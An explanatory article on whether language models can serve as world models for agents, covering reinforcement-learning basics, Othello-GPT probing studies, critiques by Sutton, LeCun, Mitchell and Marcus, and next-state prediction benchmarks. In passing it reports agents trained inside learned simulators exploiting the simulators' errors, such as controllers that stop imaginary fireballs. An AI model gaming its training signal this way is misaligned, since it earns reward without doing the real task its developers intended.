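# Language models as world models for agents

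## What does it mean to use a language model as a world model?

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts what an environment will be like after an action, given what it is like now. A robot with a good world model can predict that a glass pushed off a table will break, without having to break one to find out. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Much of that text describes what people did and what happened as a result. Researchers have therefore asked whether a language model can serve as a world model. They might, for example, give it a description of a kitchen and an action, then check whether it correctly describes the kitchen afterwards.

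The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce actions and predictions together among the things called world models. A narrower sense is more useful here. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's role as a world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state. The model predicts what would change if the agent took that action.

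### Agents, states and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from rewards. The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside its control. At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, which can mean passing up a reward now. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. These definitions roughly follow the *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (first published in 1998).

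The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an environment's dynamics with one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r if the agent takes action a in state s. Summing over all possible rewards gives the transition function P(s′|s,a), which a world model is meant to approximate. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans, and its battery is either high or low. If it searches for cans on a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it searches on a low battery, the battery may run out, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. A short table of these transitions, with their probabilities and rewards, is a complete model of the robot's world, but nobody could write out such a table for a kitchen.

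The definition assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property). Often the agent can't see the whole state and gets only an observation, such as a camera picture, a web page, or a sentence about a closed drawer. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adds an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after an action and the state it leads to. The paper's agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every state it might be in.

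Their small example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. Each move takes the agent in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each look-alike square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.74. Although the agent has seen only blank squares, it can tell roughly where it is because it remembers its actions and has a model of what they do.

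Under partial observability, a policy has to depend on the history h of observations and actions so far, and a world model predicts the next observation, P(o′|h,a). This prediction can combine knowledge of the environment's dynamics with guesses about what the agent hasn't seen. For example, predicting that an agent will see forks when it opens a drawer requires knowing that opening a drawer reveals its contents, and guessing from where people usually keep things that the contents are forks.

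### Learning with and without a model

A model-free method learns its policy directly from trial and error, without predicting the next state. A model-based method has or learns a model and uses it to plan, considering possible situations before the agent is in them. Planning is attractive because trial and error requires the agent to explore by trying actions whose results it does not know. Zhu points out that in the physical world, each attempt takes time, may damage something and often cannot start again from the same position.

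Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) combined the two approaches. A Dyna agent uses its experience both to improve its policy and to update a model of what its actions do. It then improves the policy further on steps that the model generates. It does no planning between perceiving and acting. Sutton assumed that the learned model would often be wrong.

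In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy without letting it act in the real environment. Their test game has the player dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use those numbers and the player's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The policy, a controller with 1,088 parameters, then learned to play entirely inside these predictions. In the real game, it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that counts as solving the game.

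Training an agent in a model rewards it for exploiting any errors that work in its favour. In that experiment, some early controllers found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. The severity of the problem depended on how much randomness the predictions included. With very little, the controller lasted 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the game, slightly worse than random play at 210. With much more, it lasted 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

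Ha and Schmidhuber's model was also trained from scratch. Random play provided enough training data because the game was simple, but they note that in a harder environment, an agent must learn to get around before it can see most of what there is to model. A language model might fill this gap by supplying a prior, a set of expectations about the environment before the agent has any experience in it.

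### A cup under a tap

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) splits a single step into parts, using the example of an agent turning on a tap above an empty cup in a sink.

| Moment | Tap | Cup | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action (s) | off | empty | off |
| Direct effect of the action (s_act) | on | empty | off |
| After the environment's own change (s′) | on | full | off |

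In their notation, slightly simplified:

s_act = F_act(c, s, a)

s′ = F_env(c, s_act)

Here a is the action of turning on the tap, and c is a message that describes the task and may include the rules of the game. The function F_act covers the action's direct effect (the tap runs), and F_env covers what the environment then does by itself (the cup fills). A third function determines the reward and whether the task is over. In this game the outcome is certain, so P(s′|s,a) is 1 for the state in the bottom row and 0 for every other state. In a real kitchen, there would also be a small probability that the cup tips over.

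If an agent turns on a tap above an empty cup, a model that only matched actions to their direct effects would correctly predict that the tap is on but wrongly predict that the cup stays empty. Predicting that the cup fills requires knowledge of commonsense dynamics, the ways ordinary situations change that most people understand without being taught. In this study, GPT-4 was much worse at predicting such environment-driven changes than direct effects. Many steps involve no environment-driven change; taking an apple, for example, changes only where the apple is.

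*Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also requires a world model to determine whether the agent can take an action at all, before predicting its effects. In the paper's cooking example, the water is boiling and there is sea salt, but the pepper has run out, so the cook can add salt but not pepper.

### From the next word to the next observation

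A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, its developers run it over an enormous collection of text and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to each token that in fact came next. The result assigns a probability to any text, one token at a time:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂|x₁) × … × P(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This formula has no states or actions, but text can describe both. Zhu writes an episode as a task g followed by alternating observations and actions: g, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on. If the text stops after an observation, the language model predicts an action and so serves as a policy. If it stops after an action, the same model, with the same weights, predicts an observation and so serves as a world model. In the tap example, we give the model a description of the sink and the sentence "You turn on the tap", and the text it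 generates next is its prediction of what happens.

A language model gives probabilities of text, but a world model should give probabilities of events. After "She turned on the tap", a novelist might well write that the telephone rang, since hardly anyone bothers to write that the cup filled. Prompting the model for the state of every object in the sink reduces this problem but does not remove it. Zhu warns that plausible sequences need not mean accurate dynamics, particularly for unfamiliar actions and over many steps.

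A correct prediction can also come from sources other than pre-training. The prompt may state the rules or include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting, as opposed to zero-shot prompting, which includes none). Someone may also have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on records from the environment. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without the game's rules in the prompt. The runs without rules come closer to showing what pre-training contributed, but they do not isolate it completely, because such models go through further training, including reinforcement learning, before release.

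### Four uses of the same knowledge

Suppose the agent's task is to get a full cup of water. The simplest approach is to ask a language model for an action. Given the task and a list of possible commands, the model will very likely rank "turn on the tap" near the top. The agent can follow the suggestion or, if it is still learning from rewards, try the suggested actions first. The model doesn't output a prediction about the cup, so any knowledge of dynamics behind its suggestion stays implicit.

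An agent can instead predict what each candidate action would lead to and compare the predictions with its goal before it acts. Li and colleagues describe WebDreamer, a web agent that uses the language model GPT-4o to predict the page that would follow a click, then scores the click based on the predicted page. A rollout is a series of these predictions in which each step builds on the one before, so mistakes carry over into later steps.

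The language model can also write the rules as code, such as a few lines of Python that change a cup's state to full when it is under a running tap. Li and colleagues call the language model the author of the world model in this case, and the world model itself is the program together with whatever runs it. A program gives the same answer every time, and people can inspect and correct it. This approach suits games and software better than housekeeping, where the rules are too many and too open-ended to list.

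Finally, developers can use the language model's knowledge in training. They can start a policy from the language model's weights instead of random ones, perhaps after training the model to predict next states. Or they can have the language model simulate the environment to produce experience for the agent to learn from. In Simia, another system in the survey, a language model simulates the user, the agent and the environment. It produced more than 90,000 transitions from a handful of seed records, with no access to a real environment. An agent trained on simulated experience may learn to exploit the simulation's errors, as did the controllers that learned to stop imaginary fireballs.

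Success at one of these uses is weak evidence about the others. Predictions that are accurate enough to rank three clicks may be far too inaccurate for training a policy over a million simulated steps, and a model that suggests sensible actions may be unable to predict their effects in any detail.

### Knowledge that an agent can use

A language model may also contain a fact about dynamics that doesn't help an agent, because the model doesn't use it when planning. In preliminary trials, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 had knowledge of what actions require and bring about, but did not necessarily apply it when it wrote a plan. They needed a five-step prompting procedure to draw out the knowledge, and then fine-tuned two separate models on the results, one for preconditions and one for effects. In the tap example, a model might answer correctly that the cup has to be in the sink first,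 and still write a plan that runs the water while the cup is in the cupboard. Carrying out the plan would expose this error, which a quiz would miss.

Li and colleagues report a similar finding for a Minecraft agent that collects rules from its own successes and failures. The bottleneck was getting the stored rules to the planner. They also describe the opposite failure, in which the planner receives a prediction that is nearly all correct but leaves out what the agent needs. For example, a predicted shop page can closely match the real one but lack the product the agent was looking for.

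An agent that knows the dynamics perfectly must still work out which actions to take. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a Rubik's cube, which someone may be unable to solve even if they know exactly what every turn does.

### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from simulated environments, and a few of them keep turning up:

- TextWorld is an engine that generates text games, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands.
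- ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as putting a hot potato on a countertop, in text and in a matching visual simulator.
- VirtualHome simulates household activity through short commands; *World Model Implanting for Test-time Adaptation of Embodied Agents* (2025) lists "grab apple" and "open fridge" among them.
- ScienceWorld is a text environment for school science experiments, such as melting or boiling a substance.
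- WebShop is a simulated online shop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request.
- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, with resources to gather, tools to make and monsters to fend off.

The designers of a simulated environment determine what counts as a correct prediction in it. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan et al., 2020) defines the dynamics of each text game in a formal planning language and generates the observations from templates. The single command "heat" stands for a whole series of robot movements. When a command fails, the game returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason. A world model for ALFWorld has to predict that response too, and it can do so perfectly without any information about how long a potato takes to get hot.

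## Why would predicting text teach a model what actions do?

The argument is that predicting text well requires knowing what actions do. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "I left the milk on a high heat while I answered the door, and when I came back it had boiled over." Pre-training penalizes the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the real ending. The penalty is 4.6 if the model gave "it had boiled over" a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gave 50%.

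Recipes, repair manuals, accident reports, bug reports and novels are full of the results of actions, and a model that correctly predicts those results will predict the text better. Memorising the training text isn't enough, because nearly every new passage differs from it in some detail. So training should favour weights that compute a result from something like the process that produced it, such as milk being heated over time. Zhu adds that the same records can train a model to infer an action from the situations before and after it.

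The disputed step is the last one, from predicting text well to modeling the process the text describes. Training rewards any computation that predicts the right words, whether or not it resembles that process.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare the training text to the output of a camera, meaning the whole chain that leads from the world to what people put on the internet, and from there to what developers collect, filter and cut into tokens. They argue that to predict this output, a language model needs some model of the world that the camera records. A rival idea is that a language model only has to simulate one author at a time. They find this implausible for large models because what people write depends so much on their surroundings, as a cook's next sentence may depend on what is happening in the kitchen.

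They expect such a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings with high fidelity and distant things that have little influence on the text with low fidelity, because more detail about the world brings smaller and smaller gains in prediction. The model would represent the milk in more detail than the gas main under the street. They also hedge the claim itself, saying that it applies "at least at a high level of capabilities" and including a loose collection of heuristics in their list of things a language model might be instead.

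### Predicting people or predicting the world

Richard Sutton, whose Dyna agent learned its model from its own experience, thinks the argument confuses two kinds of prediction. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say," which he distinguishes from predicting what will happen. In his view, people have a model of the world, and language models imitate people.

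Sutton also counts something as a prediction only if the agent sees what happens and changes when it was wrong. A chatbot's weights stay the same when a user gives an unexpected answer, so in his view it never expected anything. Patel objected that a language model will answer if asked what the user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that answering a question about the future is not the same as being surprised by it. He rejects the idea of text as a prior on similar grounds, arguing that a prior has to be about some truth and that there is no fact about the right thing to say in a conversation.

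The best reply is that much text records what happened in the world, so it is not speech in Sutton's sense. Events determined the tokens in a compiler's error message, a server log or the result column of a lab notebook, and pre-training corrects the model's predictions of those tokens just as it does for an opinion column. An agent, unlike a chatbot making conversation, can also check its expectations against what happens, because the environment returns an observation after every action. An expectation learned from text can then serve as a prior in the sense Sutton requires.

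The reply doesn't address Sutton's point about learning after training. An agent can add a surprising observation to its prompt and use it from then on, but its weights do not change. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. He and Javed call this the big world hypothesis in Sequoia Capital's undated interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

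One could test Sutton's view in cases where people commonly misdescribe what happens. A model that only imitates people should repeat their mistake, while a model that had learned the underlying process from more careful records should not.

### Actions that people rarely take

Even accurate records leave out many actions, because they mostly describe what somebody had a reason to do. Hardly anyone has written about putting a kettle in the fridge or typing a shopping list into a search-and-replace box, but an agent that explores will often do such things.

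People's choices about when to act also distort the records. In stories where someone calls the fire brigade, the house is usually damaged by the end. A model that tracked only correlations would therefore predict that calling the fire brigade leads to fire damage. The agent needs to know what would happen to this particular burning house with and without the call. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, Yann LeCun makes the same distinction between models that predict how the world will develop and models that predict the result of a hypothetical intervention.

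Prompting a language model gives the first kind of prediction. Hubinger and colleagues explain that the model treats the prompt as evidence about what sort of world would have produced the text, including what happened before the events it describes. If the prompt reports that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, a good predictor infers that the treasure is already there today. This inference is sound for predicting a document, but an agent that used it to choose actions would go to Toronto to dig with no reason to expect treasure there.

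A prompt that describes everything that influenced the choice partly corrects this distortion, because the choice then gives the model no further information. Once the prompt describes the house fire, the call to the fire brigade is no longer evidence of a fire, and the model can predict the call's effect without the distortion. Text also covers more failed and foolish actions than one might think. For example, a warning never to pour water on burning oil describes the result of an action that the writer hopes nobody will take. Still, we should expect a model trained on text to predict worse as actions get stranger, and the experiments on games and taxi routes described below fit that expectation.

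### Too little of the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, now runs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models by means other than predicting text. He told an audience in April 2026 that current AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He added that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. The next section covers measurements of next-state accuracy, which can settle that second claim. His reasons for expecting text to fall short are theoretical.

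One of Yann LeCun's arguments against training AI on text alone concerns the quantity of data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his arithmetic. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, which at about three bytes each he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, for a total of about 115 terabytes. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone as the largest language models get from text.

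The other reason is that text is made of tokens from a finite list, so a language model can give a probability to every possible next token. LeCun and Manyika discuss why this fails for video, where nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames. Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable. LeCun's remedy is to train a network to produce an abstract representation that leaves out what it cannot predict, and to predict that representation instead of the frame itself. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports him saying in July 2026 that video models built this way can already flag physically impossible events.

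The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks, because equal amounts of data can teach very different things. Most of what reaches a child's eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment before. The text also contains a lot about which solvents catch fire and what a delete command does to a folder, while the child's 115 terabytes contain nothing about either.

LeCun's point about abstraction can also be used to argue for text. "The cup is full" leaves out every ripple on the water. The writer has already discarded the unpredictable details, and an agent that plans in such terms may not need them. It will need them when the task depends on something people can do but can't put into words, such as judging how hard to squeeze a paper cup. The objection is therefore serious for robots but much less so for agents that work with code or web pages, which observe mostly text. LeCun grants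 something close to this in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report on a talk in Seoul, where he says that next-word prediction does well at programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences.

### Many small rules instead of one model

Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus define a world model by its internal structure. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) says it must capture causes and be compressed, rather than being a huge store of statistical associations, and should make answers easy to get. Her example is an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system that anyone can turn to a given date. She contrasts it with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by piling circles upon circles. She suspects that language models are closer to Ptolemy's system. They may hold an enormous "bag of heuristics", rules that each cover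 a narrow case, which would explain why they do well on familiar problems and sometimes fail on unfamiliar ones.

Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, calls for systems to keep a lasting internal record of the things in some part of the world and update it as they change. Any chess program keeps such a record of which piece is on which square. Marcus argues that language models do not, and he cites their chess as evidence. They open well because the openings are in the training text, but later in the game they start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, yet it made that move in a reader's game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play an illegal move within four moves in one game and six in another.

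Those games date from the first half of 2025, and far stronger models have since replaced those that played them. The games are evidence of what training had achieved by then, but they can't show that text is unable to supply a model of the board. The argument about structure doesn't depend on the date. But a network can have a record of the board that nobody labelled as one, and the only way to find out whether it does is to examine the network's internals.

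Mitchell thinks people probably also use a mixture of abstract models and special rules like those in a bag of heuristics. An agent can get the right prediction from one simple rule or from hundreds of clumsy ones, as long as the rules cover its situation. The difference between the two kinds of model matters when the situation is new.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to look inside a model. It uses Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change a disc several squares away, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

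Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It started from random weights and had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. Nothing in its training data stated that there was a board, that there were two players or that discs change colour. One version learned from human championship games, and the other from games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

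The researchers used probes to check whether the large network represented the board. A probe is a small separate network that predicts some fact from activations, the numbers the large network computes on the way to its answer. Here the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty.

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | none | about 112,000 | 20 million |
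| Top prediction is an illegal move | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares that the best probe gets wrong | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Memorization doesn't explain the low error rate. The researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. That network's error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02%.

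A probe might find information that the network never uses. So the researchers changed the activations partway through the computation until the probe detected a different colour for one disc, then let the network finish. If the network relied on its internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors in the predicted set of legal moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

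Mitchell was not impressed at first, because the probes in this study were themselves small neural networks with a hidden layer and might have computed the board from a compressed list of moves. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which swaps at every move, rather than by colour. With the categories changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the old categories. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was now enough to change a disc on the internal board, and left 0.10 errors on average. Mitchell and some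 collaborators tried to refute this result and failed.

*MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learn several variants of the game at once, distinguishes a world model in the sense used for agents from a weaker sense, in which any internal representation counts if it is enough to reconstruct the hidden state. An internal board alone meets only the weaker definition, but in Othello the difference is small. To represent the board correctly after twenty moves, the network must have computed the effect of those moves. A researcher could add one more move to the list, apply the probe again, and read off the next state. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that marks which discs the latest move turned over, which is close to a direct record of an action's effect.

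### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT sometimes gets the legal moves right before it gets the whole board right. This complicates the summary of earlier work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which is that the network updates the board and then reads the legal moves off it. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the board first came out entirely right with the layer at which the legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a shortcut will often work.

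Mitchell describes a later analysis, from 2024, in which student researchers looked at how individual neurons contribute to the network's representation of the board. One neuron stood for a rule like "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's." Many such rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but added together they nearly always give the right board. The students' best guess was that the network has no short general procedure for turning discs over. If so, what it learned would be useless on a ten-by-ten board, where a person who knows the rules could start playing at once.

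*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the newest re-examination, tests directly for rules. It sorts illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could tell all three from legal moves and from one another. A second method needs no labelled examples and measures only how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, it picked out the illegal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the network's activations do respond to broken rules, although faintly by this measure. As the game goes on, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves rises, reaching 7.1% at move 58, though its most probable move is almost always legal.

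### What detours revealed

A network can lack a coherent model even when the board can be read from its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for coherence. In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the same moves are legal next. A network with a coherent model should therefore treat those histories alike, and it should distinguish histories that lead to different boards.

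Cao and colleagues recount that the Othello network trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games failed. The championship network would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

The same study trained networks on New York taxi journeys, each given as a start, a destination and a list of turns, without a map. The networks produced valid routes to new destinations almost every time. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the turns a network allowed, and it included streets that do not exist, some running over the top of others in impossible directions. They also sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, forcing a detour that a driver who knows the city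 could handle. When they did this at about 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from a network trained on efficient journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

Good drivers and good Othello players rarely make bad choices, so a network trained on their choices gets few examples of what follows one. A taxi network trained on random wandering handled detours far better than the ones trained on efficient routes, and the Othello results also favored random data. Neither comparison is clean, because the random data was also far more plentiful. The Othello network trained on championship play had under 1% as many games as the one trained on random play. But both results are what one would expect if a model learns what actions do mainly from examples of a wide range of them, including pointless ones.

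*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, describes a stricter test that uses planetary orbits. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network relied on something like Newton's laws. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong, and when the researchers fitted a formula to them, they got a strange law that changed with the sample of solar systems. The network behaved as though it had learned separate rules of thumb for predicting orbits.

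The result matters when an agent has to apply its knowledge to a task that its training never included, as a language model usually must when someone puts it to work in a new environment. Prediction alone arguably requires less. Kepler described the planets' orbits correctly without any notion of gravitational force, and an agent that only needs to know where Mars will be next month could do without it too.

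### Game records and ordinary text

Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, the taxi networks only on routes and the orbit network only on simulated positions, so none of them learned from ordinary text. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven other models, including several familiar language models, but these were also trained on Othello moves before researchers looked for a representation of the board in them. AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work when he wrote in 2023 that language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical analysis of such claims, concludes that the interventions support the narrower claim that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves.

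There is less evidence from inside models trained on ordinary text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark of Llama-2, a general language model from Meta. Linear probes could recover the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures and events, from its activations. But these are fixed facts, and recovering them doesn't show whether the model represents the effects of actions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment from 2021, in which researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained language models on simple artificial stories and puzzles. The activations encoded the current state of the story's world, at least weakly, though the fine-tuning may be partly responsible.

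It is hard to say whether a model can learn what actions do more easily from games or from text. A list of Othello moves contains everything that determines the board, without errors, while a story about a kitchen leaves out almost all of the kitchen, which makes text harder to learn from. But text can also state rules directly. Othello-GPT had to infer how discs turn from millions of games, and the orbit network was never given Newton's law, whereas a language model has read both rules many times. It may still fail to apply the rules it has read when it predicts, as ChatGPT's jumping queen shows.

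### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone trained it to predict. The proof assumes the agent can already reach those goals, so it doesn't show that predicting text teaches a model what actions do.

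The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state in full, that the rules stay the same, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must accept goals made up of several steps in sequence, up to some maximum length n. On every such goal, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, one can calculate the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), from the agent's choices alone. The possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so agents that can handle longer goals must contain more accurate models.

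In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a certain move succeeds nine times in ten, and the agent will try it ten times. It can aim either for more than k successes or for at most k, and its first action commits it to one of them. With k set to 8, the better choice is "more than 8", which comes true 74% of the time. With k set to 9, the better choice is "at most 9", which comes true 65% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the move can raise k step by step, see the agent switch goals when k goes from 8 to 9, and conclude that the move succeeds about nine times in ten. The agent could not have chosen well without something equivalent to this probability, even though it never stated one. The paper also proves that agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals don't need such a model.

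The theorem assumes that the agent already succeeds at long and varied goals, an ability it could have gained through years of trial and error without any training on text. The theorem also doesn't show that training on a lot of text produces a capable agent. If a language model were trained further on an environment's records and then did well there, the theorem might apply, but its model of the environment could have come entirely from those records.

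The theorem would support text pre-training only if researchers first showed that a model fresh from pre-training, with no practice in an environment, reaches nearly every goal in it about as reliably as possible. Most environments of interest also break the theorem's other assumptions, since an agent on the web or in a kitchen sees only part of the state. To measure how much pre-training teaches language models about actions, researchers therefore have to ask the models what particular actions will do and compare their answers with what happens.

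## How accurately do language models predict the results of actions?

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4. They collected 76,369 transitions from 31 text games, each about an everyday or scientific idea such as the temperature of bath water or the mixing of paint. A transition consists of an action and the states before and after it, and each state lists every object with its properties. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of these transitions, choosing for each action verb up to ten that changed something and up to ten that changed nothing. They always gave GPT-4 the true current state and had it predict a single step. The prompt also included one or two worked examples from another game.

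These are its best scores on transitions that change something:

| What GPT-4 had to predict | With the game's rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transition | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| The action's direct effect | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| The environment's own change | 49.7% | 24.4% |

The rules helped most with the environment's own changes, where they doubled accuracy from a poor 24.4%. Without rules, GPT-4 had to rely mostly on its earlier training, which can provide the knowledge that a hot bath cools but not how many degrees per turn the game's programmer chose. The rules also raised GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the score and whether the game was over, from 61.5% to 81.8% with rules written by a human expert and to 92.1% with rules a language model wrote from the game's code.

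GPT-4 mostly got simple on/off properties right. Its errors were concentrated on properties that required arithmetic (such as temperature), common sense (such as what a camera is focused on) or scientific knowledge. When it predicted a whole transition at once, it also left some properties unchanged, even though it predicted them correctly when it had to work out only the changes caused by the environment. This suggests that some of its errors came from failing to use knowledge it had.

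People predicted better than GPT-4, though on a small and deliberately hard sample. The researchers drew 20 transitions from each of the five games in which GPT-4 had done worst at direct effects, aiming for ten it had got right and ten it had got wrong. Four of the researchers then made the predictions themselves and averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score is close to 50% by design, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary transitions. The people also got only half of the transitions right in a game about clean energy, so common sense alone was not enough for these games.

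Average accuracy over all transitions can hide lower accuracy on those where something changes. *RLVR-World* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, reports that GPT-4 is 64.8% accurate overall, with 73.9% where nothing changes and 51.6% where something does. After reinforcement learning on such transitions, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came close to GPT-4's overall accuracy but was still less accurate than GPT-4 where something changed.

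### Five environments and three examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested newer models on a wider range of environments. Four of these were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld and WebShop. In the fifth, StableToolBench, the model has to answer requests as an online service would, for example a directory of bank codes. The researchers gave each model the real history of an episode and the next action. The model then had to reproduce the environment's reply word for word and predict whether the task was complete. Some of the results, in percent:

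| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 44.5 | 45.8 | 7.9 | 58.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 56.9 | 49.0 | 14.1 | 64.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
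| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the prompt also described the complete starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards. The model therefore had little to guess about what the agent hadn't seen, so those two columns mainly measure its knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o, yet without examples it scored well below GPT-4o in three environments. With three examples, it gained more than 30 percentage points in each of the three text games and overtook GPT-4o everywhere except StableToolBench, where both stayed at zero. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 could already predict much of what would happen but worded it differently from the environment. ScienceWorld, for instance, returns "The door is now open", and a model that describes the same event in different words scores zero.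 Three examples can show a model this phrasing, but they can't teach it how heating, opening and carrying work. The examples may also have shown GPT-5 a few real conventions, such as which commands fail, so wording may not account for the whole gain.

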